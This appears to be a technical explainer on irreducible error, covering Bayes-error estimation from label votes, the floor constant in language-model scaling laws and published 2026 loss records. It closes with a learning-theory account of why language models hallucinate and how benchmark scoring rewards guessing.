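When the inputs take only a few possible values, researchers can estimate the Bayes error directly. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) does this with a *table lookup*. For each combination of input values, the table holds the prediction that worked best in the training data, with no theory about how the combinations are related. If every combination occurs often enough in that data, the table's error on new cases is close to the Bayes error.

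They then define the *completeness* of a theory as the share of the achievable improvement that it delivers:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive rule} - \text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of the naive rule} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

In the papaya example, a naive taster who calls every papaya tasty is wrong 35 percent of the time, the rule "yellow ones are tasty" is wrong 25 percent of the time, and the best possible rule is wrong 15 percent of the time. The yellow rule removes 10 of the 20 percentage points of error that the best rule removes, so it is 50 percent complete.

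Completeness helps researchers decide whether to look for a better model or for new inputs. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people value gambles, was 95 percent complete in their data, although its predictions were still far from exact. A better formula with the same inputs would gain almost nothing, so progress requires new inputs. The best model they tested of how people imitate random sequences was only 24 percent complete, which leaves plenty of room for a better model with the same inputs.

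A rule's completeness depends on the available inputs and the mix of cases. If tasters could also smell which soft green papayas are good, the lowest achievable error would fall to 7.5 percent, and the completeness of the yellow rule would fall to 36 percent even though the rule had not changed. On an island without soft green papayas, the yellow rule would be the best possible rule and therefore 100 percent complete.

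The method fails when there are too many combinations of input values. In the random-sequence problem, the inputs had 128 possible values, so the table was easy to fill. In the Fragile Families data, a table would have almost as many rows as families, most with a single observation.

### Counting disagreement among labellers

Photographs have the same problem, since no two are alike. But researchers can ask many people to label the same photograph, and *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses these labels to estimate the Bayes error without training a model.

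Suppose that each image $x_i$ belongs to one of two classes, and let $p_i$ be the probability that its label is "animal". As with the four kinds of papaya, averaging the smaller of the two probabilities gives the Bayes error, here estimated from $n$ images:

$$\widehat{\text{Bayes error}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(p_i,\, 1 - p_i)$$

In practice, the share of labellers who choose "animal" stands in for $p_i$. The table shows three invented images with 50 votes each, first from people who saw the original photograph and then from people who saw a tiny, blurred copy.

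| Image | Votes on the original (animal : object) | Smaller share | Votes on the blurred copy | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a frog on a leaf | 50 : 0 | 0% | 48 : 2 | 4% |
| a bird in flight | 45 : 5 | 10% | 40 : 10 | 20% |
| a dark speck in the sky | 30 : 20 | 40% | 27 : 23 | 46% |
| **Average** | | **16.7%** | | **23.3%** |

The calculation uses only the votes, so it works even when the images or medical records must stay private. If the probabilities are exact, 10,000 images give an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of the true value with 95 percent probability, however complicated the images are.

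With few labellers, the estimate is too low on average. With only one vote per image, it is always zero because there is no second vote to disagree with the first. For an image that splits people evenly, the smaller share among 50 votes averages about 44 percent instead of 50. The bias is much smaller for clear images. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that if at least 90 percent of people would agree on the label for each image, an estimate from 50 votes per image is at most about 0.2 percentage points too low on average.

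Ishida and colleagues collected votes on how to label the images in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They divided the pictures into two groups, with items such as shirts and coats in one and items such as shoes and bags in the other, and estimated a Bayes error of 3.48 percent. An ordinary neural network, scored against labels drawn at random from the votes, was wrong 3.85 percent of the time. If the estimate is right, a better network could lower the error by less than 0.4 percentage points. Sharper pictures might lower it by more, because the originals are larger and much clearer than the versions in the data set.

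They also applied the method to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the reviewers' average score in place of votes. The estimates ranged from 6.8 percent for 2017 to 9.6 percent for 2022. The label here is the conference's decision to accept or reject a paper, so the figures estimate how often the best guess based on the scores would miss that decision, not how often the decision was wrong about the paper's quality.

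### When the labellers are biased

The method gave an impossible result on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs. A neural network called a Vision Transformer misclassified only 0.05 percent of the photographs when sorting them into animals and objects, which was below the method's estimate of the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve.

Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had in effect memorised parts of the test. Its error rose on a version without duplicated images, and rose further on a newly collected test set, but stayed below the estimated floor. The way the images were labelled is a better explanation. The original labels started from internet searches for words such as "frog", before anyone shrank the images. The roughly 50 people who voted on each image saw only the shrunken version, so they were less certain, like the second group in the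 table. Their votes therefore reflected a harder task than the one on which the network was scored. The network's error was about equal to the estimated floor, or slightly above it, when measured against labels drawn from the votes.

Overconfident labellers cause the opposite error. If people who are really 80 percent sure all give the same answer, the votes show no disagreement and the estimate is too low.

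Ushio and colleagues correct such distortions with one trusted label per image. If the trusted label matches the majority for 99 percent of the images with a vote of 40 to 10, the correction counts these images as 1 percent uncertain instead of 20 percent. Their preferred method, *isotonic calibration*, fits probabilities as closely as possible to the trusted labels, with the constraint that an image with a larger share of "animal" votes never gets a lower probability. They prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images grows, as long as the distorted shares still rank the images correctly. On CIFAR-10 the correction removed the severe overestimate.

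The condition about ranking is essential. If half the images are animals, a procedure that assigns a probability of 50 percent to every image is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an estimated error floor of 50 percent even when the classes are easy to tell apart. A milder version of this problem occurs when people are equally divided over two images but a network could classify one of them with certainty from details that people overlook. The correction averages the probabilities for the two images, so the estimate is again too high. In simulations, the estimates remained accurate as long as fewer than about 2.5 percent of pairs were ranked in the wrong order.

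How can anyone check such an estimate when the true floor is unknown? A test called FeeBee, which Ushio and colleagues use, adds a known amount of noise. It replaces a fraction $\rho$ of the labels with coin flips, which changes the Bayes error from $B$ to

$$B_\rho = \frac{\rho}{2} + (1 - \rho)\,B$$

If some classifier is wrong only 0.05 percent of the time, $B$ must lie between 0 and 0.05 percent. Replacing 20 percent of the labels then raises the floor to between 10 and 10.04 percent, and a good estimate should fall within that range. Across six data sets of images, texts and conference reviews, estimates from isotonic calibration fell outside the permitted range by about 0.3 percentage points or less on average. Beta calibration, another standard method, missed it by almost 9 points on Fashion-MNIST. The test is much less informative for hard tasks. If the best classifier is wrong 20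 percent of the time, the same change gives a permitted range of 10 to 26 percent.

### Wrong answers in the test set

The same formula describes a test set with careless mistakes in its answer key. Suppose coin flips replace 2 percent of the answers, so that 1 percent are wrong. A perfect classifier would then appear to be wrong 1 percent of the time, and no improvement to the model could lower that figure.

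The formula holds for any fixed classifier, not just the best one, so we can also use it to calculate true error from measured error. A classifier with a measured error of 1.5 percent on this test has a true error of (1.5 − 1)/0.98, or about 0.5 percent. Two thirds of its apparent mistakes are mistakes in the answer key. Over a million decisions it would make about 5,000 errors, not the 15,000 we would expect from its test score.

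Random mistakes in the answer key don't change the ranking of classifiers on average, because they shift and scale all the error rates in the same way, but systematic mistakes can reverse the ranking. If the key labels every wolf as a dog, and the training labels come from the same source, a network can learn to call wolves dogs and score perfectly on them, while a classifier that recognises wolves is marked wrong. Counting votes won't reveal the problem if the labellers all make the same mistake.

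## The constant term in language-model scaling laws

Researchers estimate how predictable text is by training language models of increasing size, fitting a curve to their losses and calculating where the curve levels off. That level is a constant in the fitted formula, which they often call the irreducible loss. They use this method because almost every long passage occurs only once, so counting votes or filling in a table doesn't work for running text.

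The losses come from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The text is cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it after "I really like". The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity because *perplexity* is its exponential. A loss of 1.69 nats per token is a perplexity of 5.4, which means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens.

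### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose that after "I really like" the next word is "chocolate" half the time, "music" a quarter of the time and "you" a quarter of the time. Let $P(y)$ be the true probability of a word and $Q(y)$ the model's. For any word,

$$-\ln Q(y) = -\ln P(y) + \ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Averaging both sides over the words that really occur gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln Q]}_{\text{expected loss}} = \underbrace{H(P)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{D(P\|Q)}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

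The *entropy* is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, here 1.04 nats. A model that gives "chocolate" and "music" a quarter each and "you" a half has an expected loss of 1.21 nats. The extra 0.17 nats is the KL divergence, which also measured how wrong the Bayesian learner's coin models were. It is never negative, so better training can reduce the loss by at most 0.17 nats.

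The same sum describes file compression. If we write "chocolate" as 0, "music" as 10 and "you" as 11, a long list of these words takes an average of 1.5 bits per word, which equals the entropy. A code based on the model's probabilities would give the short symbol to "you" and take 1.75 bits per word. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) applies the theorem to language models. Because of this theorem, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

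Like any Bayes error, the entropy of text depends on the inputs. Someone who sees only the word "like" is less certain of the next word than someone who has read the whole page. Entropy also depends on which texts we collect and how we split them into tokens, so it has a definite value only when all three are specified.

Entropy also doesn't depend on the computing power available for prediction. A page might describe a long calculation and then print a thousand digits of the result. Given the description, the digits have zero entropy, but a model that can't carry out the calculation can only guess, with a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per digit. The lowest loss any practical model can reach may therefore be higher than the entropy.

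### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The team used its results to choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, and the formula is now named after that model.

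The three terms roughly match the parts of a learner's error. Hoffmann's team interpreted $E$ as the entropy of natural text. The second term is approximation error, the penalty for using a network of limited size. The third is the penalty for training on finite data for a finite number of steps, which combines estimation and optimisation error.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For those numbers, the formula gives

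$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94$$

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, which takes about a hundred times as much computation, it gives

$$1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81$$

The hundredfold increase halves the reducible part, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again and lower the loss by only 0.06.

The formula's limit also depends on whether the model size or the amount of data is fixed. If the model stays at 70 billion parameters and the data grow without end, the loss approaches 1.77. If the data stay at 1.4 trillion tokens and the model grows without end, the loss approaches 1.85. It approaches 1.69 only if both grow without end.

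In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the original paper's figures and refitted the formula. Their constants were $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2{,}085$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$.

| | Constants from 2022 | Constants from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
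| No limit on either ($E$) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, but their predictions diverge for larger models. Their estimates of the limit differ by 0.13, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much computation. With the 2022 constants, the predicted loss of the larger model in the table would be slightly below the limit estimated in 2024.

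### Is the constant the entropy of text?

The entropy of an artificial language can be calculated. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small language models to predict random walks on a network of points. In one experiment, the network had 8,192 points and 53,292 links, so each point had an average of about 13 neighbours. At every step the walk moved to a neighbour at random, so even someone with a complete map would have a loss of about 2.6 nats per step, which is the entropy of the walk.

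A simple learner can approach this figure by counting how often each move occurs. Barkeshli and colleagues show that its expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = E + \frac{B}{D} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{D^2}\right)$$

where $E$ is exactly the entropy. If the learner already knows the links and only has to estimate their probabilities, $B$ is about half the number of free probabilities, or 49,000. The excess is then 0.05 nats after a million steps and 0.005 after ten million. The neural networks in the experiment followed similar curves, although nothing in the walks has the power-law patterns that many theorists consider the source of scaling laws.

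We don't know the true probability distribution of real text, so a trained model's loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy. If the fitted curve extrapolates correctly to very large scales, $E$ is also an upper limit, because it is the loss that a certain kind of model would approach. It equals the entropy only if the divergence between those models' distributions and that of the text shrinks to zero.

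Barkeshli and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a smooth curve is evidence of this. They reproduced the main scaling results for language with two-layer networks that see at most 100 tokens. Such a network can't use a name that appeared 300 tokens earlier. Its loss can't fall below the entropy given 100 tokens of context, which is presumably higher than the entropy given the whole document, and we can't tell from the shape of the curve which of the two limits applies.

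They also object to the formula itself. They argue that it has little theoretical support and often fits measured losses much worse than other methods do. They prefer to fit one curve at a time, varying either the size of the model or the amount of data:

$$L(N)_D = E_D + A_D N^{-\alpha_D}, \qquad L(D)_N = E_N + B_N D^{-\beta_N}$$

Every constant now depends on what is held fixed, as its subscript shows. This includes the exponents, which the Chinchilla formula assumes are the same everywhere. A small neural network trained on the measured losses predicts the loss for new combinations of size and data. It fits better within the measured range, but it doesn't produce a constant that could be mistaken for the entropy.

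The constant and the exponent also depend on each other. Leaving out the constant can make the estimated exponent less than half its proper value. The reverse problem is that curves with very different constants can look the same over the range that anyone has measured. Here is an invented example, with $x$ as the size of the model relative to the smallest one:

$$L_1 = 1.5 + 0.5\,x^{-0.1}, \qquad L_2 = 2\,x^{-0.021}$$

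The first curve has a floor of 1.5 and the second a floor of zero. From $x = 1$ to $x = 100$ they are never more than 0.01 apart, which is less than the typical difference between two training runs. At $x = 10{,}000$ they differ by 0.05, and at a million by 0.13. This example is deliberately hard, and a floor is easier to estimate from a steeper curve. But the same problem occurred in a study of models trained on program code, where one formula implied a substantial floor and another implied a floor near zero.

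Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted exponential curves, which flatten out quickly, and the mean squared error of the power laws was usually 5 to 100 times smaller. That is good evidence against a sudden levelling-off within the measured range, but it doesn't help to choose between two slow curves with different floors, which is the choice that matters here.

### A lower limit with the same data

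The constant also depends on how the models are trained. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They asked this because each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent, while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters and gave each the same 200 million tokens of web text. The usual rule from the Chinchilla work, 20 tokens per parameter, would pair that much text with a model of 10 million parameters.

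The experiments began with the common practice of going through the text several times and making the model larger. Too many passes raised the loss on new text because the model was fitting accidents of its training text. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. These results alone would have suggested that larger models had nothing more to gain from this text.

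The next recipe added much heavier *weight decay*, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training and so discourages the model from fitting accidents. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, against a customary 0.1. The loss now fell steadily with size, and four model sizes gave the fit

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

with $N$ in billions. The predicted limit for ever larger models was therefore 3.43. (It is so much higher than Chinchilla's 1.69 mainly because 200 million tokens is a tiny amount of text. The texts and tokens also differ, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.)

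Then they trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same text, each with a different random start and order of examples, and combined their predictions. To see why this *ensemble* helps, suppose that the next word is "chocolate" and that two models give these probabilities:

| | chocolate | music | you |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
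| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Averaging the models' logits, as Kim and colleagues did, amounts to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Each model alone has a loss of 0.69 on this word, and the ensemble has a loss of 0.59. The geometric means never add up to more than 1, so rescaling never lowers the probability of the right word. The ensemble's loss is therefore never higher than the average loss of its members, and it is strictly lower whenever they disagree.

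The excess loss fell roughly in proportion to one over the number of members, towards a limit of 3.34. Three members, with 900 million parameters between them, were enough to get below 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. When Kim and colleagues chose settings to suit large ensembles, with more passes and less weight decay for each member, the limit fell to 3.27. Letting both the number and the size of the members grow lowered the limit further. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or about a billion tokens, to match that last limit.

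These limits are extrapolations, and the one for single models comes from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to only four points. Repeating the fit with other random seeds moved the limits by at most 0.02, but that check doesn't test the choice of formula. Still, the gap between 3.43 and 3.34 is several times larger than that variation. The three-member result was measured, so only the figure it is compared with depends on the extrapolation.

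Kim and colleagues also trained a single model of 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, a technique known as *distillation*. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage and also got below 3.43. According to the fitted formula, ordinary training with heavy weight decay brings a model of this size to about 3.60. A better model of the same size was therefore possible, but ordinary training on these tokens failed to find it, so at least that part of the gap closed by the ensembles can't be approximation error.

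The 3.43 was thus irreducible given the text and the training method, much like the nearest-neighbour method's 18 percent error.

The models with lower losses also performed better on tasks. On three standard tests of simple science and physical reasoning, the best ensemble scored 9 percent higher on average than the best model without heavy weight decay. In a second setting, continued training on mathematical text, ensembles that made several passes over 4 billion tokens outperformed the default method with 73 billion tokens.

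How far this extends to the largest models is less certain. Kim and colleagues found that the limits follow a scaling law as the amount of text grows. The law predicts that the advantage will persist, but this prediction is extrapolated from limits that are themselves extrapolations.

### The loss records of 2026

Companies rarely publish the losses of their best models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December.

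The loss in OpenAI's record changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It then dropped sharply over the following models, up to GPT-6.2. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates of this ratio range from about four to ten, depending on the fit, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report by the Swedish news site Techkoll.

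Anyone who fitted a curve with a constant term to the models up to GPT-5.2 could easily have put the floor just below the flat stretch, and would have been proved wrong within months.

Several explanations of the drop are possible, and they can be combined.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research yielding results all at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research and then used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit before. gw doesn't claim this is certainly true, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

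Another explanation is that research itself has sped up. Mowshowitz takes the record as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. Faster research should keep the slope steep, whereas after a catch-up it should return to roughly its old value. With less than a year of data after the bend, it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference gives a little support to the idea that some of the sevenfold ratio comes from OpenAI's unusually slow start. However, a catch-up at OpenAI can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic. The companies used different test data, so the levels of their loss curves aren't comparable.

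The measurement may also be wrong. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, that the company introduced with GPT-4o. If a tokenizer cuts the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, an equally good predictor has an 11 percent higher loss per token. Without a correction, the change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the early slope look too flat. The tokenizer changed too early to produce the drop in 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

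The test consists entirely of code, so a different mix of training text could also affect the score. Raschka mentions the share of code as one thing companies adjust to improve pretraining. A model trained on more code would probably score better on this test even if it predicted other text no better.

The record plots loss against dates, while the scaling formulas relate loss to model size and the amount of data. This is the record's largest gap for estimating a floor. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. Under any single Chinchilla-type formula, repeatedly multiplying size and data by the same factor reduces loss by less each time. An acceleration in the decline therefore means that size or data grew much faster than before, or that the recipe improved and the old curve no longer applied. Without the sizes, we can't tell which. If the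 recipe changed, as seems likely over four years, the 13 models lie on several curves and a constant fitted to all of them has no clear meaning.

The entropy of this code, given the context the models see, is at most the lowest loss OpenAI measured, give or take the sampling error of a small test. The measurements set no lower limit above zero. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's own post lists the unknown floor among its difficulties.

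Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The floor matters for these limits because a fall in a model's loss from 0.5 to 0.4 removes a fifth of the reducible loss if the floor is zero, but half if the floor is 0.3. Larsen and colleagues are not much troubled by this, because they think the case for slowing down is already strong enough without knowing how far the loss could fall.

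They worry more about developers who manipulate the figure. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing it. Auditors would notice such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones. A high loss is therefore weak evidence that a model knows little.

The floor estimates the entropy of text, so even an exact value would not be an error rate. Someone who writes "I really like music" has made no mistake, even if a reader expected "chocolate". Much of this entropy comes from such free choices, including the names programmers give to variables in code. A model with a loss of 1.69 nats could in principle answer every question correctly.

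Capability can also improve while the loss stays the same. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, when reinforcement learning trains models to solve problems and act as assistants. Techkoll reports Kaplan's observation that this stage brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. Conversely, two broad indices of AI capability show no bend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which can raise test results with little change in loss.

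## Language models answering factual questions

Many sentences can continue in several acceptable ways, but a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a *hallucination*.

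The paper uses learning theory to explain why such answers appear after pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors, and why later training has not removed them.

### Giving answers and judging them

The argument compares producing a valid answer with judging whether a given answer is valid. We can use a model's probabilities for both tasks by classifying an answer as valid when its probability is high. If a model trained on a certain text classifies answers poorly, it must also produce wrong answers.

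In the judging task, half of the cases are valid answers from the training distribution, and the other half are wrong answers picked uniformly at random. Let $K$ be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $k$ the largest number of valid ones. The model accepts an answer if it gives that answer a probability above $1/K$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{k}{K} - \delta$$

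where $\text{err}$ is the chance that the model produces a wrong answer and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of cases it misjudges. The last term, $\delta$, measures *calibration*. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those answers make up.

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors and that the model faces the same mix of questions as in training. It holds for any architecture, but it is informative only if wrong answers far outnumber valid ones and $\delta$ is small. The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately:

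- *Accepted wrong answers.* Each one makes up at most $1/(2K)$ of the judging cases for its question, but the model produces it with a probability above $1/K$. These answers therefore add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$.
- *Rejected valid answers.* Suppose they make up a share $s$ of the training distribution, and so $s/2$ of the judging cases. The model must then give a probability of at least $s - \delta$ to answers it rejects. Valid answers can take up at most $k/K$ of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/K$. The rest goes to wrong answers.

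In an invented example, a model always gives the correct birthday for 80 percent of the questions it gets. For the other 20 percent it has no information and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the true date along with the false ones. These rejections of the true date are its only judging mistakes, and they occur in 10 percent of the judging cases. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is 2 × 10 − 0.3 = 19.7 percent. The actual error rate is 20 × 364/365, or 19.9 percent.

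Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the total probability of the accepted answers were too high or too low, multiplying their probabilities by the same factor and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 would lower the cross-entropy loss, so a flexible enough model will make that adjustment during training. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which the paper reprints, fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

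### A model that cannot choose the pronoun

A language model can misjudge answers because its class of models is too limited. A *trigram* model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", and the only options are "her mind" and "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability $q$ in both. It is wrong with probability $1-q$ after "She" and $q$ after "He", so its average error rate over the two sentences is one half whatever $q$ is.

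Kalai and colleagues derive the same figure from a version of their bound for multiple-choice questions. With $C$ options, one of them right, the error is at least $2(1 - 1/C)$ times the error of the best judge in the class. Here $C = 2$ and a trigram judge can do no better than a coin flip, so the bound is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½. All of this is approximation error, because the start of the sentence determines the right pronoun. A model that uses the previous eight words can avoid it, but models that count word sequences need exponentially more data as the sequences get longer.

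Larger models have similar weaknesses. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes it hard to count letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. If the two models learned from similar text, as the authors assume, their different answers are due to the models rather than the data.

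### Facts seen once

Language models get birthdays wrong for another reason. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Each birthday is fixed, which makes the Bayes error zero, and a large network has room to store the date. The model is wrong because it hasn't seen that date in training, so this is estimation error.

We can estimate how often a model will face such a gap by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Suppose the text mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local councillors once each. Two of these ten mentions concern a person who appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is 20 percent. This is because if we remove one of the ten at random and treat it as the next mention, it concerns somebody new to the other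 nine only if it is about one of the councillors. The method goes back to Alan Turing.

Let $\text{sr}$ (for "singleton rate") be the share of $N$ training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If the right answers are random and independent of each other, and each can be written in only one way, then with a probability of at least 99 percent

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

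For a calibrated model with 100 million examples of birthdays and a singleton rate of 20 percent, this gives an error rate of at least 18.0 percent. An efficient algorithm can provably stay calibrated and err at most 20.1 percent of the time, so the bound is nearly tight. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound is useless.

The errors fall on people the model has never seen. The councillors only help to estimate how often questions about unseen people will come up. The theorem doesn't imply that the model gets the councillors wrong, since it can memorise a birthday it has seen once.

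In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version that did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". The evidence for the relationship is fairly good. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the 2025 paper, reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between errors, singletons and calibration.

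References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear in many places, yet language models have been notorious for inventing them. This doesn't contradict a lower bound, which allows any amount of additional error. The revised paper suggests that neural networks store titles less reliably than a database would, which would make invented references an example of error caused by a poor model class. That may be right, but the paper doesn't test it, and a theory with two possible causes of error can explain almost any pattern of errors after the fact.

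### Saying "I don't know"

The model in the birthday example can avoid all of its errors by answering "I don't know" in the 20 percent of cases where it has no information, if we count this as a valid answer. It still can't recognise the true dates, so it misjudges the same 10 percent of cases as before. But it now often gives an answer that its training text never gives to those questions, which raises $\delta$ from zero to 20 percent, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

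Pretraining discourages a model from answering "I don't know". When the training text contains the true date, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has a loss of $\ln 365 \approx 5.9$ nats. A model that gives 99 percent to "I don't know" and spreads the rest evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats. Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem about singletons already allows for them.

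Several authors, including Xu and colleagues in 2024, have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of *base models*, which are models straight after pretraining. A program that used a calculator and a database of answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

It would also be of little use for most questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and later Kalavasis and colleagues, proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data can avoid invalid statements only by failing to produce the full range of valid ones.

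### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a model should answer depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ expects $p - L(1-p)$ points from answering, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A birthday picked at random has a 1/365 chance of being right, so guessing it is better than abstaining only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1/364 of a point.

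Most tests of language models have no penalty for wrong answers. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give it less credit than an answer rated fair despite factual errors. The researchers argue that developers who use such scores to choose between models end up with models that guess.

Results from two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent, wrong on 20.8 percent and gave no answer to the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6 percent and wrong on 76.8 percent. The table scores these results under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

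| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence exceeds | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −171.2 | −670.6 |

o4-mini scores higher when there is no penalty for wrong answers, but GPT-5-mini is far ahead when the penalty is 1 or more. A model that never answered would score 0, which is higher than both models' scores in the last three rows. The comparison is harsh because nobody had told the models about a penalty.

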